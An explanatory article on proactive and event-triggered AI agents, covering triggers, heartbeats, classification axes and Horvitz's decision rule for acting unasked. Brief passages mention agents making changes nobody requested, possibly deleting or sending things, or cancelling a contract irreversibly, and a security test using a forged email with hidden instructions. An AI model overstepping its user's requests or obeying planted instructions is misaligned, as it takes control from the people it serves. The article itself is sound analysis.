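# Proactive and event-triggered AI agents: acting without a user prompt

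## Agents that act without a prompt: the background

Proactive and event-triggered AI agents are programs built around language models. They begin work without a user typing a request at that moment. An event-triggered agent starts when something happens in a connected system, such as an email arriving. A proactive agent acts on needs its user has not stated. Many current products do both. Most people first used language models as chatbots, where the person always writes first. An agent that starts by itself may read a mailbox overnight, investigate a software fault as soon as a colleague mentions it, or message its user first.

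### Models, prompts and agents

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text that plausibly follows it. In a chatbot, the user's latest message is the visible part of the prompt, and the surrounding software adds the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A model alone can only write, so it needs other software to carry out what it writes, such as searching a mailbox or changing a calendar.

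Developers now usually call that arrangement an agent. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of the term before settling, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Suppose a user wants to know when a software subscription renews. The model requests a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The harness, the software around the model, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model reads them and requests one message in full, the harness fetches it, and the model answers and stops. Willison considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because in some systems one model already sets goals for another. His definition therefore covers agents that no person has just prompted.

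"Without a prompt" is imprecise, because a model always needs some input. In OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own machines, a timer sends the model stored text exactly as if the user had typed it. This differs from a chat in who wrote the text, how long ago they wrote it, and how much of the task it specifies.

### What starts an agent

A trigger is whatever starts a stretch of agent work, and a run is one such stretch, from waking to going back to sleep. The term "run" comes from *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An always-on agent keeps its memory between runs and wakes repeatedly for an indefinite period. Despite the name, the guide explains, it sleeps most of the time. When an event arrives, the agent wakes, does its task, saves a record of what happened, and goes back to sleep.

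Four kinds of trigger can start an agent's run. The first, and the familiar one, is a user's message. The second is a scheduled time, such as every weekday at eight. The third is an outside event, such as an email arriving or a programmer changing some code, which other software usually reports through an automatic notice. The fourth is the agent's own review of mail, calendars and unfinished work, in which it judges whether anything calls for action.

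Different triggers can start the same task. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, part of the documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, describes how a user can save a prompt once and attach one or more triggers to it: a schedule, a call from another program, or an event on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code.

An idle agent cannot start its own review, so developers use a heartbeat, a recurring timer that wakes the agent to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent receives stored instructions to read the user's checklist if there is one, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards, so the user sees nothing. If there is no checklist, the run still goes ahead and the model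 works out what to do. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another agent, Hermes, where the recurring instruction enters the current conversation as an ordinary user turn whenever the conversation is idle and the interval has passed.

Mechanically, a heartbeat is a scheduled trigger. It differs from a nightly report because the user sets when the agent checks, but not what, if anything, it should do as a result. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which covers agents that analyze data alongside people, classifies triggers differently, by mechanism. It distinguishes triggers internal to the agent, instructions from another agent, and signals from the infrastructure. A heartbeat doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories, because the infrastructure wakes the agent but any reason to act comes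 from the agent itself.

### A changed renewal date

An ordinary office email can illustrate how much agents vary. This example is adapted from Reynar's (2026) *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an essay on the blog of this+that, a company that sells software for handling such messages. A software supplier emails a firm's office manager to say that the annual plan will renew on November 1 instead of December 1, at a new rate. The budget holder has budgeted the payment for December. The supplier did not copy her in, and the office manager, who gets a lot of email, does not think to tell her.

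An agent that waits for a request can search the office manager's mail and correctly tell him when the plan renews, but only if he asks. If he does not, the budget holder learns of the change when the charge appears.

Now suppose he has an agent with a fixed task. Some weeks earlier, he set it up to check every supplier email for contract dates and copy them into a shared calendar. When the email arrives, the agent starts within seconds and adds November 1 to the calendar, without anyone typing a request that day. The agent has done everything its instructions cover, but the budget holder still does not know unless she happens to look at the calendar.

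A proactive agent might start from the same email, or find it at the next heartbeat. It reads the new date, opens the budget, finds the payment under December, and sees that the budget holder was not on the email. It then drafts a note to her and asks the office manager whether to send it. He never told it to compare renewal dates with budgets or to keep the budget holder informed.

In their survey *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) frame the underlying question as who first decides what should be done. The office manager decided this weeks ago for the fixed-task agent, while the proactive agent itself decided that the budget holder ought to hear about this. On their definition, a timer that a user sets in advance does not make a proactive decision when it goes off, even though the machine starts the interaction. Others use the term more loosely. In their research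 workshop proposal, *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that people apply "proactive" to simple reminders and recommendations as readily as to systems that anticipate what a user is trying to do.

The proactive agent in this story succeeded because it had access to the budget as well as a capable model. Reynar doubts that a personal assistant would get so far, because it reads the applications its owner has connected and works on its owner's behalf. It might well flag the email to the office manager and do nothing more. Reynar's company sells a product that competes with such assistants, but his point about access still holds, because an agent cannot notice a conflict between two documents when it can read only one.

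### Scheduled jobs, rules and early assistants

For decades, computers have acted without needing a new request each time. Unix has had a scheduler called cron since the 1970s, and administrators still use it to make nightly backups or send weekly reports. Rules let events trigger actions too. An email filter moves a message to a folder when the sender matches a list, and from 2011 the web service IFTTT, short for "if this then that", let ordinary users link a condition in one application to an action in another. In each case, a person writes both the condition and the response beforehand. A rule could have forwarded the supplier's email to the budget holder, but only if someone had foreseen that this supplier would change a date that mattered to her. Reynar observes that few teams build automation for unusual messages and that most handle them by hand.

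Another line of work tried to offer help at moments the user had not specified. Assistants of the 1990s, such as Microsoft's animated paperclip, monitored what a person was doing and interrupted with suggestions. They had some freedom over when to offer help but very little over what to offer, because their makers had written the suggestions in advance. Research on such systems made the most progress on timing. In the survey *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An credits the work of 1999 to 2017 with a rigorous account of how much interruptions disrupt people, but adds that it lacked an agent that could do much after interrupting.

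With language models, nobody has to write the response to a trigger in advance. A model can read an email whose wording nobody anticipated, work out that a date has moved, and plan the next steps, including a note to someone no rule mentions. The triggers have hardly changed, and Hermes even calls its scheduler cron. However, a user who switches on a heartbeat cannot know in advance everything the agent will do, as they could by reading an old forwarding rule.

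### From developers' tool to consumer product

By September 2025 the tool loop was common enough among developers for Willison to treat the meaning of "agent" as settled. According to Anthropic, running the loop unattended many times a day also required models that were better at judging what a user wants and when to check in, and that were cheaper, above all on long tasks. Its Opus 5.5 model cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 40 percent less on typical workloads. Cost matters more here than in a chatbot because the agent spends money on checks that turn up nothing. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the restricted first release of Dots, the company's always-on agents, partly by the computing power they use. On December 2, 2026, about two months after the launch,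 OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription at no extra charge and credited gains in efficiency.

Always-on agents are now mass-market products. Meta released its assistant Muse on September 8, 2026, and the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated more than 10 million US downloads within 40 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Some of those downloads came from heavy promotion, since Muse accounted for an estimated 39 percent of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October. Seven-day retention in the US was 30 percent. Weekly users are a better sign of actual use, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reported 3 million at the start of October. None of these figures separates requested help from unrequested help. Based on his own early use of Muse and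 Dots, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks unrequested help will keep people using such products, because a person who can ask an assistant for anything often cannot think what to ask.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of work on these agents answer different questions. Theorists ask when an agent should act. One paper organizes the literature around a single rule, that an agent should step in only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. Applying the rule to the renewal date shows what someone would have to estimate before deciding that the note to the budget holder is worthwhile, but it doesn't supply the estimates. Product documentation and published code cover practical matters, such as what can start a given agent and what it may do by default. A developer can learn from them that a heartbeat fires every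 30 minutes, but not how often the resulting messages are useful.

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test situations with scored answers, measure whether a model alerts the user to the email that matters and stays silent about the others. Tang and colleagues conclude that these offline scores alone do not predict how much people will benefit from using the system. To measure that benefit, researchers have to observe users and find out, for example, whether an office manager was glad of the agent's draft, lost his train of thought, or switched the agent off. Their tools for doing this are still poor. Zargham and colleagues point out that the common usability questionnaires have been validated only on systems that wait for the user, and An regards evaluation as the main bottleneck in the field. Mobile health researchers can randomize the timing of a prompt and measure its effect on an accepted health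 outcome, but nobody has an equivalent measure for general assistance.

Security experiments test what an outsider could make an agent do, for instance with a forged renewal notice containing hidden instructions that arrives while nobody is watching. They can prove that an attack works under the conditions the experimenters chose, which may make it easier or harder than in a real office. Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong in use, but they rarely include the number of runs without trouble, so readers usually can't tell how often a failure happens.

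## How mode of invocation and initiative differ from autonomy and task length

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) distinguishes "autonomous" from "proactive", which writers on agents often use interchangeably. An autonomous agent can act without supervision, while a proactive agent decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. This distinction is incomplete, because an agent can start by itself and still only follow predefined instructions, and it can work for days without ever choosing its own work. A description of an agent therefore needs to cover its mode of invocation, initiative, autonomy and task length.

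### The four axes

Mode of invocation is the kind of trigger that starts the agent, such as a user's message or a scheduled time. Initiative is how far the agent itself chooses what to work on, beyond what anyone specified. An agent that starts without a prompt can appear to be acting on its own initiative even when it has chosen almost nothing. For example, a timer might start an agent at 2 a.m. every night to read the night's logs and email the administrator a short summary of which backups succeeded. The administrator chose the task, the hour and the layout of the email when she set it up.

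Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without supervision or approval once it has started. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks it in five levels by the user's role, which is operator at the lowest level, then collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The paper defines the user as whoever "issues an initial request for the agent's services", whether human or AI, so the scale ranks only what happens after a request. A coding agent that finishes a two-day job without asking the programmer anything belongs near the top, even though it did nothing until the programmer typed the request.

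Task length is how much work one assignment involves, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. A coding job that would take that person two days counts as two days' work even if the agent finishes it in three hours. Task length doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running. An always-on agent may keep its memory for months but do only ten seconds' worth of work each time it wakes. A long task also doesn't necessarily give the agent any choice about the aim. Replacing one outdated function throughout a large program, for example, can take days. Bui and Evangelopoulos reserve "long-horizon" for a different property, where evidence arrives over time and the right action changes with it. A task could fit their description and involve very little work, such as waiting three weeks and then sending a one-sentence message.

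An agent can have high initiative and low autonomy. For example, an assistant might listen to a conversation through an earpiece and whisper a name or a figure when it judges that the wearer could use one. It chooses when to speak and what to say without being asked for each hint. But it can only whisper, and the wearer decides whether to use the hint. *Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) cites a real system of this type, LlamaPIE, among proactive conversational agents.

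A prompted agent can show initiative too. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to fix a parsing error, a fault in how a program reads its input. While fixing it, the agent finds and repairs a separate defect in the same pipeline. The user started the run but didn't ask for the second repair. The extra work is welcome in this case, but the same habit could lead a prompted agent to delete or send something its user never mentioned.

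The table sets these cases beside the two agents that handled the supplier's email about an earlier renewal date.

| Case | Mode of invocation | Initiative | Autonomy | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup summary | Scheduled time | Low: a person chose the task, hour and layout | High, over a tiny task: nobody approves the run | Minutes |
| Two-day coding job | User's message | Low: the agent chooses methods, the user the aim | High: no approval until the end | Two days |
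| Whispering assistant | Agent's own review of the conversation | High: it picks the moment and the content | Low: it can only suggest | Seconds |
| Repair of a second, unmentioned defect | User's message | High: nobody asked for this repair | High: the agent changes the code without asking | Minutes to hours |
| New renewal date copied to a calendar | Outside event | Low: the user fixed the task in advance | High: nobody approves the entry | Seconds |
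| Draft note to the budget holder | Outside event or heartbeat | High: no instruction mentions her | Low: the agent asks before sending | Minutes |

The same email can start either of the agents in the last two rows, and the agent with less initiative has more autonomy. The office manager can therefore infer little about what an agent will do next from what triggered it.

Initiative is easy to confuse with autonomy because an agent on a two-day job makes hundreds of choices that nobody specified, such as which file to open first. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy chooses its means, like a drone that receives a destination and plans its own route. Motivational autonomy concerns the goals themselves. On the four axes, "autonomy" means executive autonomy, and initiative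 is closest to motivational autonomy, although an assistant can show plenty of initiative with no aim beyond serving its user. The distinction also depends on how the user words the request. If the user had asked for a working pipeline, the second repair would have been a means to the assigned goal.

Other classifications define "autonomy" differently, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* uses the word for who takes the initiative. It labels agents that act only on outside communication "external", which would cover both the two-day coding agent and a simple tool that waits for every command. Kaur and colleagues use autonomy to describe who acts and when, and a separate variable, commitment, to describe how consequential and irreversible the action is. Observing, suggesting and acting irreversibly then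 "differ minimally in autonomy". By this definition, the whispering assistant is autonomous but commits to very little. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Kaur and colleagues also separate starting unasked from going far. They argue that the greater danger comes from going far on a poor understanding of the situation.

### Pursuing goals and anticipating needs

"Proactive" has an older meaning in agent research that has little to do with guessing what a user wants. In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) proposed a "weak notion" of agency with four properties. Agents are autonomous, operating without direct human intervention and with some control over their actions and internal state. They have social ability, communicating with other agents and possibly with people. They are reactive, perceiving their environment and responding in good time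 when it changes. They are also pro-active, showing goal-directed behavior by "taking the initiative" as well as responding to their environment.

An agent can be reactive in this sense without being prompted. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter, gives two examples of agents. One is a thermostat, and the other is xbiff, a small program that watches a user's mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages. Both respond to events without anyone asking. Bui and Evangelopoulos now use "reactive" for an agent that runs only when a developer starts an interaction, so xbiff is reactive only in the older sense.

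Goal-directed behavior alone is also easy to achieve. Wooldridge points out that programmers produce it whenever they write a procedure, because they assume certain conditions and intend a certain result, which is the procedure's goal. He considers it harder to balance pursuing a goal with responding to change. An agent should pursue its goal systematically and notice when its plan can no longer work or the goal no longer matters, but it should not respond to so many changes that it never finishes anything. He compares the two failures to managers who stay on a doomed project and managers who keep switching projects, and he regarded the problem as essentially open.

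In the sense of proactivity that matters for assistants, the goal is the user's, not the agent's own. Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007), in *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent*, want an assistant to anticipate its user's needs, opportunities and problems and act on its own initiative to address them. Oh and colleagues draw on both traditions when they define proactivity as anticipatory behavior that addresses such needs "without an explicit request".

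The two-day coding agent easily passes the 1995 test because, if its first approach fails, it tries another way to reach the same result. It fails the assistant's test if it never looks beyond the job. The whispering assistant, by contrast, constantly anticipates needs but carries out no plan longer than a sentence. Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with an imagined assistant that passes both tests. When an email arrives saying that a conference has accepted the user's paper, the assistant interrupts to tell him and, "without prompting", searches several databases for travel options. It soon presents the cheapest and most convenient ones. An outside event started this agent, and in today's terms it showed high initiative, since nobody had mentioned travel, but limited autonomy, since it didn't book anything.

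### Reactive, scheduled and situation-aware agents

Bui and Evangelopoulos of Google Labs sort coding agents into three levels of proactivity. A reactive agent runs only when the developer starts an interaction, and it does not monitor events or consider possible actions between requests. A scheduled agent runs at a set time or on a predefined event. It may filter, rank or summarize what it finds, but it does not learn when interrupting a particular developer is worthwhile. A situation-aware agent continuously monitors events from code, project tools, messages and infrastructure, and repeatedly chooses whether to notify the developer, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. It weighs the expected benefit of interrupting against the disruption, and adjusts later choices based on the developer's responses.

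In their example of the top level, a payment provider announces that it will retire an old version of its programming interface in two weeks. At first the change appears only in a release note, no tests are failing, and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident, so the agent should stay silent. Later the developer begins editing the checkout code, a ticket in the team's current plan is found to depend on the old interface, automated tests start to show warnings, and the team confirms in a chat thread that it plans to migrate this week. The agent should now notify her and show her this evidence. If she then asks it to handle the routine parts of the migration, it should draft the changes.

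Suppose instead that a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another when something happens, starts an agent each time the provider publishes a release note. The agent writes a good summary but posts it in the middle of the incident. The webhook determines only when the run begins. It doesn't estimate how disruptive an interruption would be for her at that moment, or give the agent a reason to consider staying silent. She can dismiss the message, or edit or reject what the agent produces, but, as Bui and Evangelopoulos stress, her response doesn't automatically update a policy about when to interrupt. A webhook alone therefore puts an agent only on the scheduled level.

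An agent that uses webhooks can still be at the top level, however. A situation-aware agent also needs a way to receive events, and webhooks could supply many of them. It reaches the top level because it judges whether to speak after receiving an event.

The three levels therefore rank something narrower than their names suggest. The agent that repaired the unmentioned defect ranks at the bottom because a developer started the run, even though the agent chose part of its own work. The agent that drafts a note to the budget holder ranks in the middle, unless it also weighs whether to interrupt and learns from the office manager's reaction. OpenClaw's heartbeat is hard to place, because an agent that wakes, finds nothing worth raising and leaves the user undisturbed has, in a sense, chosen silence. The levels work well for judging how well an agent decides when to interrupt, but are less useful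 for describing what starts an agent or how freely it picks its tasks. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose the levels without measured results, and find that the coding products they compared cluster around the middle level.

### Five choices in designing proactive help

Oh and colleagues list five choices that a designer can make separately, instead of ranking agents by level. Task scope is whether the agent helps with the user's current task or a different one. Anticipation horizon is whether the user will need the result immediately, later in the same working session, or after that session. Activation trigger is what prompts the agent to look for useful work. Processing timing is whether the agent does that work while the user is active or during what they call sleep time, the inactive periods when it doesn't compete for computing power. Intervention depth is whether the agent prepares material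 without presenting it, suggests something for review, or executes without further confirmation.

Two of their examples illustrate these choices. In one, a user is debugging code when a calendar notice announces a research meeting in ten minutes. The agent finds the notes from the previous meeting and suggests a recap. An outside event triggers the agent, the help concerns a separate task, the need is immediate, the agent works while the user is active, and it only makes a suggestion. In the other, the agent reviews an unfinished paper on its own while the user codes, and finds that the paper needs a human evaluation, a study in which people judge the results. It prepares the materials overnight and suggests them in the morning. If spare computing power had been available that afternoon, the agent could have prepared the materials then, even though the user would not have needed them any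 sooner. The time at which the user needs a result therefore does not determine when the agent should do the work.

In Oh and colleagues' account of proactive help, the activation trigger can be a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review. Schedules have no separate category. A heartbeat would presumably count as the agent's own review, and the nightly backup summary would be excluded because producing a fixed report involves no anticipation. The inclusion of a user's request is notable because Bui and Evangelopoulos define an agent that waits for a developer as reactive. Oh and colleagues count the unrequested code repair as proactive because a request can be the moment when an agent starts looking for other needs.

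Intervention depth is similar to autonomy, but it can change from one action to the next, whereas autonomy usually describes a whole run or product. A ten-day shopping scenario from Oh and colleagues' simulated test environment varies the permitted depth while keeping the trigger and the inferred need the same. A user named Jordan asks whether a certain monitor really costs £150. A capable agent answers, works out that Jordan will also need a £10 cable, prepares a plan to buy both, and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday morning. How far it then goes depends on which of three versions of Jordan it is serving. The Reviewer wants to approve even the saving of the plan. The Planner lets the agent save the plan but must approve the purchase. The Operator lets it place the £160 order without asking again. All three let it read records and keep private notes, and none lets it submit a later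 refund claim without approval.

### Whether every trigger is a delayed prompt

A skeptic could reject the first axis entirely, because someone installed each of these agents, connected the mailbox, set the timer and wrote the text that the model receives when it starts running. On this view, an unprompted agent is responding to a delayed prompt, and saying that it acts without being asked only obscures the role of the person who set it up.

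The skeptic is right about fixed schedules. The administrator who set up the backup summary specified what the agent should do and when, and what the email should contain. She could have typed the same request every night at two and got the same result. Claude Code's scheduled routines work the same way.

With a fixed event trigger, the user knows a little less in advance about what the agent will do. When the office manager tells an agent to copy every new renewal date into the calendar, he specifies the act and its condition. He does not know when the condition will be met or what date the agent will enter, because both depend on a supplier's email. He could still recognize any resulting calendar entry as something he ordered, so "delayed prompt" remains a fair description, if a slightly stretched one.

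It stops being fair when the user gives a standing instruction, a general permission that covers many later actions. Suppose the office manager had written, "Keep an eye on our contracts and make sure nothing catches us out." Weeks later, the agent drafts a note warning the budget holder that a payment will fall a month early. The manager's instruction didn't specify the note, its timing or its content. The agent had to judge that this email, unlike the last forty, called for a warning, and it put the note together from a contract date and a budget that the manager may not have opened that month.

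When a user makes a request, he has already made the decision that an agent acting without one has to predict. Perhaps the user in this case would have agreed if asked, as the skeptic can argue, but the agent had to predict that and could have been wrong. He might have preferred to renegotiate quietly with the supplier before alarming anyone.

Some triggers have no human author, even in the loose sense. In the shopping scenario, Jordan set up the agent and asked about a price, but the agent scheduled Tuesday's stock check itself. The more follow-ups an agent plans for itself, the more steps separate its actions from anything a person typed.

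Ordinary chat requests can be as vague as standing instructions. "Sort out my inbox", for example, names hardly any specific actions. This doesn't support the objection, because how much a person specified is a matter of initiative, while mode of invocation concerns when they specified it. The delayed-prompt argument works where initiative is low and fails as initiative rises, regardless of what started the run.

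Researchers sometimes avoid this issue by looking only at the conversation. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, counts outreach as agent-initiated when the agent can message the user without a preceding turn from the user, "regardless of trigger". This definition suits a study of how people experience their companions, since an unexpected message may feel the same whatever caused it. It is too broad for deciding who chose the message, because it also covers a reminder that the user wrote for herself the day before.

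### Whether the axes move together in products

A more practical objection is that the axes are independent in principle but bundled in real products, so that running on its own is a reliable sign that an agent acts without asking. The best evidence on this is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and rates them on the five-level autonomy scale.

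Some of the findings support the objection. On business platforms for building agents, people choose the triggers, actions and limits by hand, so autonomy is low during setup. Once deployed, agents on six of these platforms often operate at levels three to five, starting when an email arrives or a database changes and running with no human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default when a user creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. By contrast, the standard chat assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI operate at levels one to three, carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next message.

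Browser agents are an exception to the pattern. A person has to prompt them, yet they operate at autonomy levels four and five, and users of two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, have no practical way to step in until the agent finishes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which also needs a prompt, ranges from level two to four and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Agents that a person invokes can therefore fall nearly anywhere on the scale. The link that Staufer and colleagues document runs mostly one way, since an event trigger makes high autonomy likely but a human prompt doesn't make it unlikely.

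The index's sample probably makes the axes look more closely tied than they are. It includes only agents with at least intermediate autonomy and the ability to change things in the outside world, which rules out anything like the whispering assistant. The ratings are based on public documentation, not tests of how the agents behave, and they don't cover initiative or task length. The index can therefore show that event triggers and high autonomy tend to occur together in business products, but not that agents that start unasked also choose their own work.

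Event triggering and autonomy are linked because the user may be absent when an event starts the agent. If an email triggers an agent at three in the morning, nobody is there to approve its actions, so a designer who wants results by breakfast may remove the approval step. But an agent can also prepare everything overnight and present it when the user returns, as the one with the unfinished paper did. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) rates medical agents separately on event-triggered activation and on human control during execution, such as confirmation steps and the ability to roll back a change. A hospital agent could get the highest rating on both if it started when a patient's vital signs became abnormal and waited for a clinician's confirmation before changing the chart.

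## The theory of when to act unasked

An agent that notices a possible need can act on it, ask the user first, or stay silent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave the standard account of how to choose. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step in a shared task. The agent cannot observe what its user wants, so it uses evidence, such as the words in an email, to estimate the probability that the user has a certain goal. It then calculates the expected value to the user of each option and takes the best one.

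### The rule and its threshold

An agent deciding whether to act unasked faces four possible outcomes, because it can act or stay silent, and the user may or may not want the action. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Horvitz uses a scale from zero to one, but any scale works because only the differences between utilities affect the choice.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the act. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

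EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(silence) = p × u(silence, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silence, unwanted)

On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines, and they cross at the threshold probability. To find it, let B be the benefit of a wanted act compared with silence, u(act, wanted) − u(silence, wanted). Let C be the cost of an unwanted act compared with silence, u(silence, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The lines meet where pB = (1 − p)C, which gives:

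threshold = C / (B + C)

The agent should act only if the probability that the user wants the act is above a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 if an unwanted act does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 0.8 if it does four times as much harm.

The threshold for acting depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted act does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A larger screen lowers it, because an unneeded window is less likely to cover the user's work. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help then does more harm.

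Asking the user first adds a third line to the graph. Asking about an unwanted act usually does less harm than the act itself, and asking before a wanted act usually makes the help a little less valuable. When both are true, there can be two thresholds, one between staying silent and asking, and another between asking and acting.

### A worked example

The agent that has drafted a note warning the budget holder about an earlier renewal date can send it, ask the office manager first, or do nothing. Suppose sending the note saves the office manager five minutes if he wants it sent, but takes 20 minutes of his time if he doesn't, because he has to explain to the budget holder that he was still negotiating. Answering a question takes him a minute either way, so asking saves him four minutes if he wants the note and loses him one if he doesn't. Doing nothing counts as zero. These numbers are invented,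 but they are enough to work out what the agent should do.

| Probability that he wants the note | Send it | Ask first | Stay silent | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17.5 min | −0.5 min | 0 | Stay silent |
| 0.20 | −15 min | 0 | 0 | Silence and asking tie |
| 0.50 | −7.5 min | 1.5 min | 0 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3 min | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 3.75 min | 3.75 min | 0 | Asking and sending tie |
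| 0.99 | 4.75 min | 3.95 min | 0 | Send |

Asking is better than silence when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.2. Compared with asking, sending the note gains one more minute if he wants it and loses 19 more if he does not, so sending is better only when p is greater than 19(1 − p), or above 0.95. If the agent could not ask, it should send the note when p is above 20/25, or 0.8. Because it can ask a one-minute question, it should ask rather than send the note when p is between 0.8 and 0.95.

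The question may take more than a minute of the manager's time if he is deep in other work. If it takes three minutes, asking is best only when the probability that he wants the action is between 0.6 and 0.85. The agent should then ask less often but, oddly, act without asking more often. This holds only if the action itself doesn't disturb him.

The 20-minute figure also applies only if he can put things right afterward. Suppose the agent is instead deciding whether to cancel the contract, the supplier will not reinstate it, and an unwanted cancellation would lose him 200 minutes. With the other numbers unchanged, asking still becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.2, but the threshold for acting without asking rises to 0.995. If he would lose 2,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.9995. If he can delete an unwanted calendar entry in two minutes, the agent should add it without asking at any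 probability above 0.5. When an unwanted act would lose him less than 1.25 minutes, asking is never the best option.

The rule lets a sufficiently confident agent cancel the contract however high the cost is, as long as it is finite. A designer who wants a person to approve every cancellation has to add that as a separate constraint.

Silence can be irreversible too. Suppose the deadline for objecting to the new rate is midnight and the manager is asleep. If the objection isn't filed, he will lose 30 minutes on top of the five that filing it would have saved him. He won't see a question in time, so the agent can only act or stay silent. A wanted act is now worth 35 minutes more than silence, so the threshold drops to 20/55, or about 0.36. Agents that run overnight will face this situation more often than chatbots, whose users are normally there to answer.

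### The value of a question

Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much better off the user can expect to be if the agent learns the answer before choosing an action. *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) gives the calculation for systems that diagnose illnesses or mechanical faults. The system finds the expected utility of the best action for each possible answer, then averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer. From this average it subtracts both the expected utility of the best action without the answer and the utility lost by asking.

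In the example, an agent that knows the answer sends only the notes the manager wants, which is worth 5p minutes on average. When p is below 0.8, an agent that couldn't ask would have stayed silent, so the answer adds the full 5p minutes. When p is above 0.8, it would have sent the note anyway, so the answer helps only by preventing unwanted notes, which is worth 20(1 − p) minutes. The answer is therefore worth more than the minute lost to the question when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, the same thresholds as before.

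The answer saves the most time at 0.8: four minutes, before subtracting the time spent asking. At 0.5 the agent is least certain what the manager wants, but the answer saves only 2.5 minutes, because the agent would most likely have been right to stay silent anyway and its mistakes would have wasted little time. A good policy for asking therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise do and how serious its mistakes would be, as well as on how unsure it is.

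The calculation assumes that the manager answers correctly. If he is in a hurry and approves one in ten of the notes he does not want, he loses an average of three minutes instead of one when the agent asks about an unwanted note. Asking is then worthwhile only above a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. An agent that asks too often could teach him to click "yes" without reading.

Planning a whole conversation this way is much harder because the number of possible question sequences grows too quickly to evaluate them all. Horvitz reports that practical diagnostic systems therefore consider one question at a time, as if they would act immediately after the answer.

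### LookOut

Horvitz's main working example of the rule was LookOut, which he and his colleagues added to Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The developers had trained the classifier on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether to act, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

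Much of the design reduced the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't identify an exact time, it displayed the relevant week so the user could finish the job by hand. If the user ignored a question, the animated character that had asked it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when the estimated probability was higher. In the formula, each of these features reduces C, which lowers the threshold of confidence at which help is worthwhile.

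LookOut also had to time its offers. The developers recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. People took longer over longer messages, though the delay leveled off for the longest ones, and LookOut used this pattern to postpone its offers until the user had probably finished reading. The simple rule omits the option of staying silent now and reconsidering in a few seconds or hours. Horvitz suggests either making the utilities depend on time or handling the delay separately, as LookOut did. His paper reports these timing data but no trial of whether people were better off with LookOut than without it.

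### Lumière and the Office Assistant

The Lumière project, which Microsoft Research began in 1993, had already tried to estimate when someone needed help with a program. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. It used a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of uncertain quantities depend on one another. The evidence included searching through several menus, undoing an action and pausing after a burst of activity. A pause could mean that the user was stuck or distracted, so the network combined it with other clues. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, a small window offered advice. A slider in that window, which the researchers called a volume control, let the user raise or lower the threshold.

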